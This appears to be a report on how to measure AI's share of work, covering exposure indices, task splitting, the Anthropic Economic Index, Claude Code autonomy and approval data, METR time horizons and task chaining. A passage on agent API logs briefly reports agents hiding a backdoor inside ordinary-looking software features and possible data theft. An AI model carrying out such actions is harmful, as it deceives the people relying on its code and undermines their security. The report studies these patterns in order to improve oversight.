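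The OECD's results look similar. 14% of jobs had a risk above 70%, another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, and the median job's risk was 48%. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% would have raised the OECD's figure from 14% to 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's, although the OECD's figure would cover more countries and use a lower threshold than theirs.

None of this shows which study was right about technology. Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018 that the 47% "wasn't even a prediction", only an estimate of what computers could take over at some unspecified time. Two years later, Frey called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there" in the New Statesman. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) cites research finding that employment in the occupations Osborne and Frey rated most at risk grew in the decade after their estimate, though more slowly than in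 low-risk occupations. A high estimate of exposure could still be right, because employers may not adopt a technology and workers may switch to other tasks.

### Splitting below the task

Gao and Huang split work much more finely. They had four language models break each of O*NET's detailed work activities into what they call micro-actions and this report calls steps. Each model drafted a sequence, read the others' drafts, wrote a combined version and voted on the results. When the vote was split, three stronger models decided. Gao and Huang dropped 126 activities that lacked agreement or a valid vote, which left 1,961 activities and 15,817 steps.

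The average activity has about eight steps, with a range from five to thirteen. That average is weak evidence of how finely work naturally divides, because the instructions asked the models for five to twelve steps. A request for three to six would presumably have produced about half as many. Three people who checked 79 of the decompositions gave them high marks, including 4.78 out of 5 for granularity, but found two recurring faults. The models sometimes padded a sequence with ceremonial steps, and they sometimes broke an activity such as planning into the work that would follow from the plan. Both faults would change the AI's share of the steps, because padding adds easy steps and the second fault replaces making decisions with carrying them out.

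The steps have no durations either. In Gao and Huang's example, a plumber repairing a burst pipe is one activity with eleven steps, including taking the request, travelling, reassuring the customer, cutting the pipe and filing the record. An AI system that took the request, extracted the address, collected payment and filed the record would do four of the eleven steps, or 36%, but those steps might take ten minutes of a two-hour job, or 8%. One of the paper's main findings is that about a third of all work consists of generic actions such as reviewing and documenting, but Gao and Huang acknowledge that this is a share of steps, not of working time.

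The new split did not change any exposure scores, because Gao and Huang had ratings only for whole activities. They sorted the steps into classes by wording and compared the ratings of activities dominated by different classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, activities dominated by physical work with tools averaged 0.05, and those dominated by planning and design averaged 0.50. The other groups fell in a narrow band between them. None of 20,000 random groupings produced a gap as large, so the extremes are unlikely to be due to chance.

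The middle band is less solid because it depends on the number of classes. With seven classes, "diagnostic analysis" is a single, moderately exposed class. With twelve, it splits into three, with averages from 0.03 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.60 for analysing data. That range is wider than the gap between the two extremes in the seven-class version. A moderate score for a coarse unit can therefore mean that AI could help somewhat with all of it, or that AI could do nearly all of one part and almost none of another, and an overseer would treat those cases very differently.

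Li and Ye found the same mixture inside a single firm. They split 32 activities into 127 tasks, and 78% of the activities contained tasks at two or more readiness levels. "System architecture design" contained all four levels, from compiling a document, which an agent could do almost alone, to choosing the architecture, which they reserved for people. They compared two groups of assessors on 12 activities. The group that rated whole activities correctly judged what an agent could do 67% of the time in one department and 73% in the other, while the group that rated tasks made no errors. But the group that rated tasks had a day's training in the method and the other had a half-day general briefing, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

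Splitting a task into subtasks only helps if there is a sensible rule for combining their ratings. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked seven language models to rate every O*NET task. Each model had to break a task into two to five subtasks, rate each one, and base the final label on whichever subtasks take most of the worker's time, known in the paper as the bottleneck. This rule was meant to stop a small component that AI can speed up from making a whole task look exposed.

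The rule also works in the other direction. In the insurance claim, the AI's 55 minutes of assessment would set the label, and the ten-minute decision to pay or refuse would have no effect on it. A time bottleneck is thus quite different from a weakest step. Mouchel and colleagues make an exception for regulated approvals that someone must give in person, but most office approvals take a few seconds on a screen. Their rule is reasonable for measuring exposure, where the question is whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but for measuring delegated authority it would leave out the decision, which is the part that matters most.

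Splitting work into broad tasks can also hide use of AI. In the version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match records of Claude use, 24% of the tasks for which people used Claude (304 of 1,288) were rated as having no exposure, compared with 12% in the unadjusted version. Most of these 304 tasks include some writing, such as critical-care nurses documenting patients' histories, but other work takes up most of the time. The rating isn't necessarily wrong, because a nurse can use Claude for notes without halving the time the whole task takes. Treating the notes as a separate task would have shown the exposure.

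### From scores to a headcount

Exposure scores are usually presented to the public as a number of workers. Mouchel and colleagues first gave each task one of three scores: 1 if a general AI system could halve the time by itself, 0.5 if it would need further software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. They then averaged the seven models' scores for each task, averaged the tasks into occupations using estimated shares of working time, and counted the workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. By the regrouping result, how people divide the work doesn't affect the averaging over tasks, but it can affect the yes-or-no judgements behind the task scores and which occupations pass the 0.5 cutoff.

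The combined effect is large. With the older 2023 scores, 36.2 million US workers (28%) are above the line. In Mouchel and colleagues' four versions, the number ranges from 30.1 million to 69.0 million (23% to 53%). The versions differ in whether the researchers adjusted the index to match records of Claude use, and in whether they gave the models a package of news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and the instruction to split tasks and find the bottleneck.

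In the unadjusted versions, adding the package lowered the average task score by a third, from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of workers above the line by 43%, from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The package was tested only as a whole, so these results don't show how much of the fall came from splitting tasks. The passages or the facts about working conditions could account for most of it. Mouchel and colleagues suggest testing the parts one at a time, and a version with the splitting instruction alone would show how much splitting contributed.

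The half credit for exposure that needs more software or image tools mattered even more than the context. No evidence can determine the right credit, because it depends on how much unbuilt software one wants to count today. The table gives the number of US workers above the line for three choices. Both new versions include the extra context.

| Credit given | 2023 scores | New index, unadjusted | New index, adjusted to Claude use |
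|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With no credit, the new index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, and with full credit it counts fewer. The same data can therefore support the claim that newer measures find more exposure or the claim that they find less. Counting only workers above 0.5 exaggerates the effect of changing the credit. Going from no credit to full credit multiplies the average exposure in the 2023 scores by 3.8, from 0.146 to 0.557, but multiplies the number of workers above 0.5 by 13.

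The choices also affect which workers count as exposed. With half credit, switching from the 2023 scores to the adjusted index lowers the share of workers in exposed occupations from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth and raises it from 34.2% to 38.4% among the highest-paid fifth. A retraining programme that relied on the adjusted index would send more of its money to well-paid workers.

Gupta and Kumar's projections for 2030 show how much a result can depend on where a threshold is set. They report that 93.2% of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will pass their moderate-risk threshold of 0.35. The high scores they single out, for credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists, are between 0.43 and 0.47. If those are the highest scores, no occupation would pass a threshold of 0.5. The scores come from a model with assumed adoption rates, so the 93.2% is an estimate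 of exposure and expected uptake that isn't based on observed work.

### Choosing a split and reporting it

Work should be split where it changes hands. Li and Ye allow only one role to carry out each task, and they stop splitting when nobody would use the pieces' outputs separately. In the insurance claim, nobody needs a half-completed log entry, so logging the claim should stay one task. The cost estimate and the decision to pay should be listed separately because the handler uses the estimate. For oversight, a change of permission should also start a new step, even if the same system keeps working and the approval takes five seconds. The decision to pay or refuse is the obvious case, but other steps also contain decisions, such as whether a claim looks fraudulent.

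Another reason to stop splitting a step once the AI does all or none of it is that further splitting cannot change an average weighted by minutes. It would take more time and change only the counts, which it can distort. Li and Ye's 127 tasks took about three weeks of joint work. An organisation with less time could split only the tasks that raters describe as partly done by AI.

Whoever writes the task list should write it before learning which steps the AI performs, and should split the people's work by the same rule. Epoch AI splits a task where its parts might be automated at different times, which is useful for following progress in AI research. But this makes the number of entries depend on expectations about AI, so a plain count of entries would be a poor measure of how much work there is.

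A second team should split a sample of the work independently, as with sorting work onto a list. When Li and Ye had two teams do this for one department with 22 tasks, 85% of the tasks matched. If the other three or so tasks all moved from the AI's side to the people's, the AI's share of the task count would fall by 14 percentage points.

Mouchel and colleagues advise anyone publishing an index for policy to state the choices behind it, repeat the main figures under plausible alternatives, let readers inspect individual judgements, and make the index easy to recalculate. For a measure of AI's share of work, that means publishing the list of steps with their weights and scores, so that others can regroup them. It also means explaining how partly automated tasks are counted and giving the result for at least one coarser split and one different cut-off. If the weights are minutes, the publisher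 should say whose minutes they are and when they were measured.

The insurer could then report that its AI system does work that used to take 85 of the 100 minutes on a claim, and that a person decides every payment and releases the money. It could add that a count of its three broad tasks gives either 33% or 100%, depending on the counting rule. If the company later lets the system release payments by itself, the share by minutes rises only from 85% to 90%, so the company needs to report the change in authority separately.

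## Reading autonomy from records of use

Companies that supply AI systems have records of how customers use their software, though they can't watch their customers work the way an insurer can watch its own staff to list the steps of a claim. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, turns such records into shares of AI use. It measures execution rather than exposure because it starts from what people asked Claude to do.

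### From conversations to task shares

For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) took two random samples from a week in November 2025: a million conversations from free, Pro and Max accounts on Claude.ai, its chat site, and a million records from its API, which other companies build into their own software. To protect privacy, a Claude model reads the transcripts and answers fixed questions about each one, and analysts work with the combined results. The model matches each conversation to an O*NET task, and a task's share is the fraction of conversations in the sample matched to it.

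More than 3,000 different tasks appeared on Claude.ai, but ten of them accounted for 24% of conversations. The most common was modifying software to correct errors, with 6% of conversations and about 10% of API records. These are shares of Claude use, so they don't show how much of all debugging Claude does. They also include use outside work, since only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations were for work, while 19% were for coursework and 35% for personal matters.

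Each conversation counts once, however much labour it replaces. Anthropic notes that a "debugging" task could mean fixing a small error or restructuring a whole codebase. Suppose nine conversations each replace ten minutes of work and one replaces ten hours. The longest accounts for 10% of the conversations but 87% of the time replaced (600 of 690 minutes). Since January 2026 the index has included Claude's estimates of how long a person would need for each task, which averaged 3.1 hours on Claude.ai. Analysts who trust those estimates can use them to weight conversations by time.

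### Automation, augmentation and autonomy

The model also sorts each conversation into one of five interaction types, which Anthropic groups under automation and augmentation. The last column of the table applies the five types to the repairs office.

| Type | Group | What the user does | In the repairs office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Asks for a reply to a tenant and takes it |
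| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Asks for a reply, then for a shorter one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task together with Claude | Rewrites a reply with Claude, paragraph by paragraph |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks what the rules on damp require |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Pastes in a finished letter and asks for mistakes |

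The automation share is the percentage of conversations classified as directive or as feedback loops. A small difference can separate a feedback loop from task iteration, which counts as augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. This is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation. If the user had also contributed a sentence, the model might have classified the conversation as task iteration.

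These labels describe the form of a conversation and give little information about who decides. If the clerk in the repairs office requests the 200 drafts one at a time, with a single instruction for each, the automation share is 100%, but delegated authority is still zero.

In January 2026, Anthropic added a rating from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, since the user gives one instruction and takes the result. But it rates low for autonomy because the translation leaves Claude little to decide.

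The automation share and the autonomy rating can give opposite results. In November 2025, about three quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with 45% of Claude.ai conversations, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), reported that three months later both augmentation and the autonomy rating had risen slightly on Claude.ai. An analyst would have inferred slightly less delegation from the automation share but slightly more from the rating.

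The rating comes closer of the two to measuring delegated authority, but it is based only on the transcript. If Claude chooses the grounds for refusing a repair, the rating should go up, whether or not a clerk later reviews the refusal.

The rating also depends on the product. In the June 2026 edition, autonomy was 0.37 points higher on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than on chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About a third of the gap came from Claude Code being used more for outputs such as apps, which leave more to decide than calculations do. The other two thirds came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, the gap was still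 0.26 points, so better models on Claude Code explain only part of it.

### The series through June 2026

The table gives the shares by the month the conversations took place.

| Edition | Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
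| March 2026 | February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Lower, no figure in the main text |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | No overall figure in the main text | No overall figure in the main text | No overall figure in the main text |

The August figures for chat are derived from the changes that Anthropic reported in January 2026, and the API figure is from the September edition, Anthropic (2025). The chat figures for February 2026 come from secondary sources, with augmentation from the trade site PPC Land and automation from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The split on Claude.ai in the March 2025 edition was much the same as in the first edition.

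The starting figures, from the first edition, come in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation, which add up to 100%. The later version gives 56% and 41%, leaving 3% of conversations that fit none of the five types. Excluding those conversations gives about 58% and 42%, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two versions treat unclassified conversations.

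The automation share of chat conversations moved most when it rose to 49% in August 2025 and then fell to 45% in November. Directive conversations rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Subtracting these from the automation shares leaves feedback loops at about 14%, 10% and 13%, so feedback loops offset some of the swing in directive use. Anthropic first took the August figures as a sign that people were increasingly handing over whole tasks. It later concluded that those figures had overstated the speed of the trend towards automation, though it still saw one.

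Several things changed between those readings besides people's habits:

- The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4 for August and Sonnet 4.5 for November. Anthropic had found earlier that different models can label conversations differently, though it describes the effects as modest.
- Claude.ai gained file creation, a memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. Anthropic suggests that these encouraged collaboration.
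- The share of conversations that fitted no type fell from 3.9% to 3.0%, which moved almost a point into the two groups.

A change in the mix of tasks could also have changed the overall automation share. Suppose 60% of coding conversations and 40% of all others are automated. If coding falls from 40% to 30% of conversations, the overall share drops from 48% to 46%, even though the rates for coding and other work stay the same. In November the shift to augmentation appeared across many kinds of work, so the mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

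The mix changed more in February 2026, when coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. New sign-ups brought in more casual users, and coding was moving from the chat site to Claude Code. Automation fell by one point between November and February, which is too little to tell whether any of these shifts caused it or people began using Claude slightly differently.

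The June 2026 edition replaced single-week samples with continuous sampling. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May. A one-week sample includes a weekend but can still coincide with a tax deadline or a school holiday. The new edition also combines chat with Cowork, so its figures for "Claude conversations" do not continue the old Claude.ai series.

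### Why API use looks so automated

A chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record in the index is one prompt and one response, which may come from the middle of a longer exchange. API requests reach Anthropic with nothing to link them to earlier ones, so the model has to label each as if it stood alone.

Suppose a programmer works with an agent to repair a faulty payment system. The programmer writes four prompts, three of them to correct what the agent has done, and after each prompt the agent calls the model ten times to read files, change code and run tests. If the whole session is classified as one record, it is task iteration, and the automation share is 0%. In API traffic, the same session appears as 40 records, of which at most three begin with a correction. Each record contains only one exchange, so it is almost guaranteed to show "minimal back-and-forth". If the classifier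 therefore labels the other 37 as directive, the automation share is 93%.

Splitting also gives long jobs more weight. If a company runs 50 fully automated jobs that need one call each and 50 collaborative sessions like the programmer's, half of its jobs are automated. In its API records, 1,900 of 2,050 calls would count as automated, which is also 93%.

The error can go the other way. Software often sends the earlier messages along with each new request, and if those include the programmer's corrections, a model might label all 40 records as task iteration. Anthropic reports that the index's API automation share "decreased sharply" in February 2026, while Claude Code made up a growing part of API traffic. Claude Code may have added many calls from sessions with a person present. Businesses could also have automated less, and the share alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

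Task labels have the same problem. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller calls, which the index labels as distinct tasks. Repairing the payment system might appear as separate records of reading documentation, writing code and testing. Coding's share of API traffic grew between November and February, but traffic did not become noticeably more concentrated in a few tasks, because the work was spread over many labels.

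Some other comparisons between chat and the API need the same caution. In November 2025 the model classified 67% of Claude.ai conversations as successful, but 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests the gap arises because people in a conversation can clarify and correct. Some API records may also come from the middle of a job and contain no finished result to judge.

### What the user wants and what the AI does

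Matching a conversation to one task also involves an implicit choice between the user's task and the AI's. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft coded the two separately. For each of 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, a language model listed which of O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities the user was trying to carry out and which the AI performed. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment, and the AI's is training someone to use it.

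In 40% of the conversations, the two lists had no activity in common. In the other 60%, they shared at least one activity but did not always match exactly. Users most often wanted help gathering information and writing. The AI most often provided information, wrote, taught and advised.

Counting conversations by the user's goal can make it look as if AI did more of the work than it did. Suppose the repairs office's clerks have 100 conversations with an assistant, all to answer tenants' letters. In 60 the assistant writes the reply, and in 40 it explains a rule and the clerk writes the reply. An index that matches tasks by the user's goal would count 100 uses of AI for answering letters, and a reader could easily take that to mean that AI wrote all 100 replies. Counting by what the AI did would instead give 60 replies written and 40 instances of advice.

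The Economic Index partly captures this distinction with its learning and validation labels, which mark conversations where the user probably still does the work. But it counts both explanations and joint drafting as augmentation, although only joint drafting replaces some of the clerk's writing. Microsoft's pairs separate the two, but neither method records who approved the letter.

The 40% figure was measured on a chatbot that could do little besides talk. An agent with access to the printer could print the document itself, and the user's activity and the AI's would be the same. A fall in the figure over time would be a useful sign that AI systems had moved from advising on work to doing it.

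### Turns, sessions and actions

Agents leave longer records than chatbots do, and an analyst has to divide those records into units before counting. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents measured turns and sessions for Claude Code, where it could follow a session from start to finish. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's API, the study could examine only single actions.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic's possible explanations for the decline are that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and that people returning from holiday may have swapped ambitious hobby projects for narrower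 tasks at work.

The median turn length and the longest turn can differ greatly within one afternoon. Suppose a programmer's agent runs for 20 turns, 19 of 45 seconds each and one of 45 minutes. The median is 45 seconds, and 95% of turns are under a minute, but the long turn accounts for 76% of the agent's working time (45 of about 59 minutes). The median is useful to an overseer who wants to know how long the agent usually runs before someone can step in. An overseer worried about what the agent does unattended needs to know about the longest turn, because the median would still be 45 seconds if that turn grew to three hours.

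Turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. Anthropic sells a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes, even though the person had handed over the same work. Agents that split work among several copies of themselves also finish sooner. A turn also ends whenever the agent stops to ask something. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice of approaches and 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation.

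The evidence on approval is reported by session, not by action. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The share of actions that run without approval could be higher. For example, if 40 of 100 sessions are on full auto-approval and have 90 actions each, while the other 60 have 40 actions each and the user approves every one, then 60% of all actions run without approval.

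Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The table converts these rates into other units, assuming that interruptions are independent and that each session has four turns of ten actions each. These turn and action counts are roughly the averages that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found for Claude Code.

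| Unit | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted (measured) | 5% | 9% |
| Sessions with at least one interruption (calculated) | 19% | 31% |
| Interruptions per 100 actions (calculated) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A supplier that wanted to show close supervision could say that experienced users step in during nearly a third of sessions, while a critic could describe the same behaviour by saying that people stop fewer than one action in a hundred.

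Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. This is plausible because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But some interruptions have little to do with control. In 32% of interruptions the person was adding missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is fine if a person will test the code later but too late if a payment has already left the account.

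In chat, experience seems to have the opposite effect. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate and much less likely to give directives than newer users. This went against its earlier hypothesis that sophisticated users would automate more. Both findings can be right, because auto-approval is a setting for a whole coding session and a directive is a form of conversation. An experienced programmer might turn on auto-approval and still correct the agent repeatedly.

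Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents on its API. A Claude model judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People had some involvement in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

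The 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and its meaning depends on the unit. Suppose the repairs assistant had permission to send letters and made nine searches before sending each one. Every letter would be irreversible, but letters would make up only one in ten of its actions. If it searched twice as many databases and sent the same number of letters, the irreversible share of its actions would fall to about one in 19. Agents look things up far more often than they make commitments, so we should expect a low share of irreversible actions even from an agent with a lot of authority.

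In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish Research also had to choose between units when it analysed Claude Code logs from outside Anthropic. It used the length of turns to study autonomy but grouped turns into sessions to study supervision, because its productivity measures fitted sessions better. The choice is sensible for its purpose, but findings about sessions cannot simply be combined with findings about turns.

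### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, although people often compare it with the length of an agent's turns. METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A higher threshold, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

METR estimated that the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, a figure Anthropic cited in February 2026. That figure is now out of date, because by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

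If a model takes 20 minutes to complete a task that would take a person five hours, Claude Code's logs record a 20-minute turn. A version of the model that was twice as fast would produce a ten-minute turn, but its time horizon would be unchanged. The horizon also stays the same if every user insists on approving each action, and it can double without users delegating any more work.

Anthropic nonetheless concludes, partly from the gap between five hours and 42 minutes, that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. The gap is poor evidence, since Anthropic itself warns against comparing the two figures. The longest turns are better evidence, because they lengthened smoothly between October and January and didn't jump when new models came out. If capability alone had been holding users back, each release should have produced a jump. The steady growth suggests that people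 gradually trusted the software with more, although improvements to Claude Code could have had a similar effect.

### Checking the labels

Nearly all these figures except the turn lengths depend on a model's reading of a transcript. For a yes-or-no label, the effect of its mistakes is:

observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

The hit rate is the fraction of automated conversations that the model labels as automated, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of other conversations that it labels that way by mistake. To take invented rates, if the true share is 49%, the hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 10%, the observed share is 49.2%. The mistakes almost cancel out because the true share is close to half. If a new model has a hit rate of 85% and the same false alarm rate, the observed share drops to 46.8%. This drop is more than half the size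 of the four-point fall between August and November 2025, and it occurs with no change in how anyone used Claude. A small difference between two classifiers therefore matters when the movements in a series are also small. Running both models on the same old sample would measure the difference directly.

Anthropic tested the classifiers it added in January 2026, including the autonomy rating, against a human researcher's judgements. For Claude.ai, it used a small set of conversations with user feedback, because it had permission to read those. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. Neither set is representative, and Anthropic claims only that the measures are directionally accurate. This is enough to support the claim that building an app involves more autonomy than translating a letter, but it is much weaker support for a change of a tenth of a point between editions.

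The errors can also be biased in one direction. When Anthropic checked the labels for human involvement by hand, the model's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. A transcript can contain a person's words, such as a comment that the agent is moderating, without that person directing anything. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. If the model mislabeled 20% of the calls that had no human involvement, the true figure would be about 66%.

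Better classifiers cannot supply context that the record lacks. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades that agents ordered took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. One of the riskiest groups of actions involved hiding a backdoor in what looked like an ordinary software feature. A log of the action alone looks the same whether an attacker or a tester ordered it. To protect privacy, the study also drops groups with too few customers or actions, so a rare but dangerous use might not appear.

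Analysts can check labels against measurements that software records independently. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic sorted about 400,000 sessions by kind of work and compared the results with automatic counts of changed lines. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes, which is good support for the labels on kinds of work. There is no automatic count of who made a decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

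In the same study, Anthropic used the logs to count decisions as well as actions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Counting prompts and actions makes the person's role look smaller than it is. A typical session has about four prompts and 40 actions, so the person contributes 4 of the 44 recorded events, or 9%, even though they make most of the choices about what to build.

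The two units are only loosely related. In sessions where people made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. Where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. A long chain of actions is therefore some evidence that the AI is deciding more, but the number of actions alone doesn't show who has authority, because Claude took several actions per turn even when people made most execution decisions.

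Combining the two decision shares brings back the problem of granularity. If a session has five planning decisions and five execution decisions, the person makes 45% of them. With two planning decisions and eight execution decisions, the person makes 30%. The model that lists the decisions determines how many of each kind there are, so the two shares are more informative separately than averaged together. Anthropic also measured them only in interactive sessions, leaving out runs with no person taking part. Those runs make up a substantial part of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions across all use of Claude Code than these averages suggest.

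## Keeping the measure comparable when AI changes the tasks

An insurer could keep the same classifier, sample and task list for years and still end up with misleading figures for AI's share of the work. Where one task ends and the next begins depends on where people pick up work and hand it on. A claims handler who used to read a damage report and then estimate the cost may now receive a finished assessment from an AI system. The system does both pieces of work, but people at the company would no longer describe them as two tasks.

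Jobs were changing in this way long before AI agents. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports the economist David Autor's finding that, between 1977 and 2018, 64.5% of the tasks that jobs lost were routine and 75.6% of the tasks they gained were abstract. If machines take over routine tasks first, a growing share of the tasks on an old list will be ones that machines now do.

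### How adjacent steps become one task

Demirer and colleagues transferred task labels to business processes to test a theory of how AI redraws tasks. In their model, a firm must complete every step in a fixed sequence. A person can do a step by hand. In an "augmented" step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an "automated" step, AI does the work and passes the output to its next step without a check. This definition of "automated" is narrower than the one in the Anthropic Economic Index, where a conversation can count as automation even if the user reads the whole result.

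In the model, every run of automated steps ends in an augmented step, and the whole run is called a chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps in response to one request and the data scientist checks only the report, the five steps become three tasks. Tasks in this model therefore depend on how the firm uses AI, whereas those in a task list are fixed in advance.

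Firms form chains because each chain needs only one check. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain, so the expected cost in working time is:

cost of a chain = time to brief the AI and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra check, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The paper gives an example with three steps:

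| Step | Time by hand | Time to brief AI and check | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two and AI does the third, at a total cost of 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain costs 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the first two steps as well, even though AI fails at the second 70% of the time and a person would be cheaper for that step considered separately. AI's share of the steps rises from 33% to 100% even though the AI hasn't improved.

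The order of the steps can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI at all. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, the firm chains them, and AI does half the work. An unordered list of the tasks would be the same in both cases.

The model also predicts sudden changes. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5, uses AI for one step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and has AI do both steps in a chain above that. AI's share of the steps would stay at 50% through years of progress and then rise to 100% after a small improvement, so a jump in the measured share is not necessarily an error.

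All this depends on the generous assumption that the person at the end of the chain catches every failure, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining would still be worthwhile if each extra step added a little checking time, but the model does not include errors that the person misses.

### Five steps with five checks or one

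Suppose the insurer's AI system does five steps in a row on each claim, from checking the cover to flagging possible fraud. It gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. At first the handler checks the output of every step, but later checks only the finished assessment.

| | Check after each step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done by AI | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
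| Points where the handler can intervene | 5 | 1 |
| Average checks per claim, including repeats | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance that the work is right when it reaches a check | 95% | 77% |

The 77% is 0.95 raised to the fifth power. Without the final check, almost one assessment in four would contain at least one mistake. The execution share is 100% in both columns, so it doesn't show that the handler has lost four of the five chances to intervene.

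Fewer checks don't necessarily lead to many more errors. If every check catches 90% of faulty work and the AI repeats whatever the handler rejects, about 2.6% of accepted assessments are wrong with five checks and 2.8% with one. But a mistake in reading the policy is harder to spot once the system has built a plausible cost estimate on it. If the single check catches only half of the faulty assessments, 12.8% of those accepted are wrong. The handler also can no longer redirect the work halfway, for example by sending a surveyor before the system estimates the cost.

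### Evidence that AI's steps cluster

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on 872 O*NET occupations, whose tasks a language model had put in order, and on 525 groups of business processes, whose order practitioners had recorded.

They expected AI-executed tasks to appear in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 steps long in the business processes. Both figures were higher than in random rearrangements of the same data, but an average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs contained only one task. Long runs were rare in these data, which come from early in the spread of AI.

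The model also predicts that an activity is more likely to go to AI when the tasks beside it do. In O*NET, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did an adjacent one, after controlling for the family of occupations or the type of activity. Whether AI did tasks two places away made no clear difference. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that some occupations use more AI throughout.

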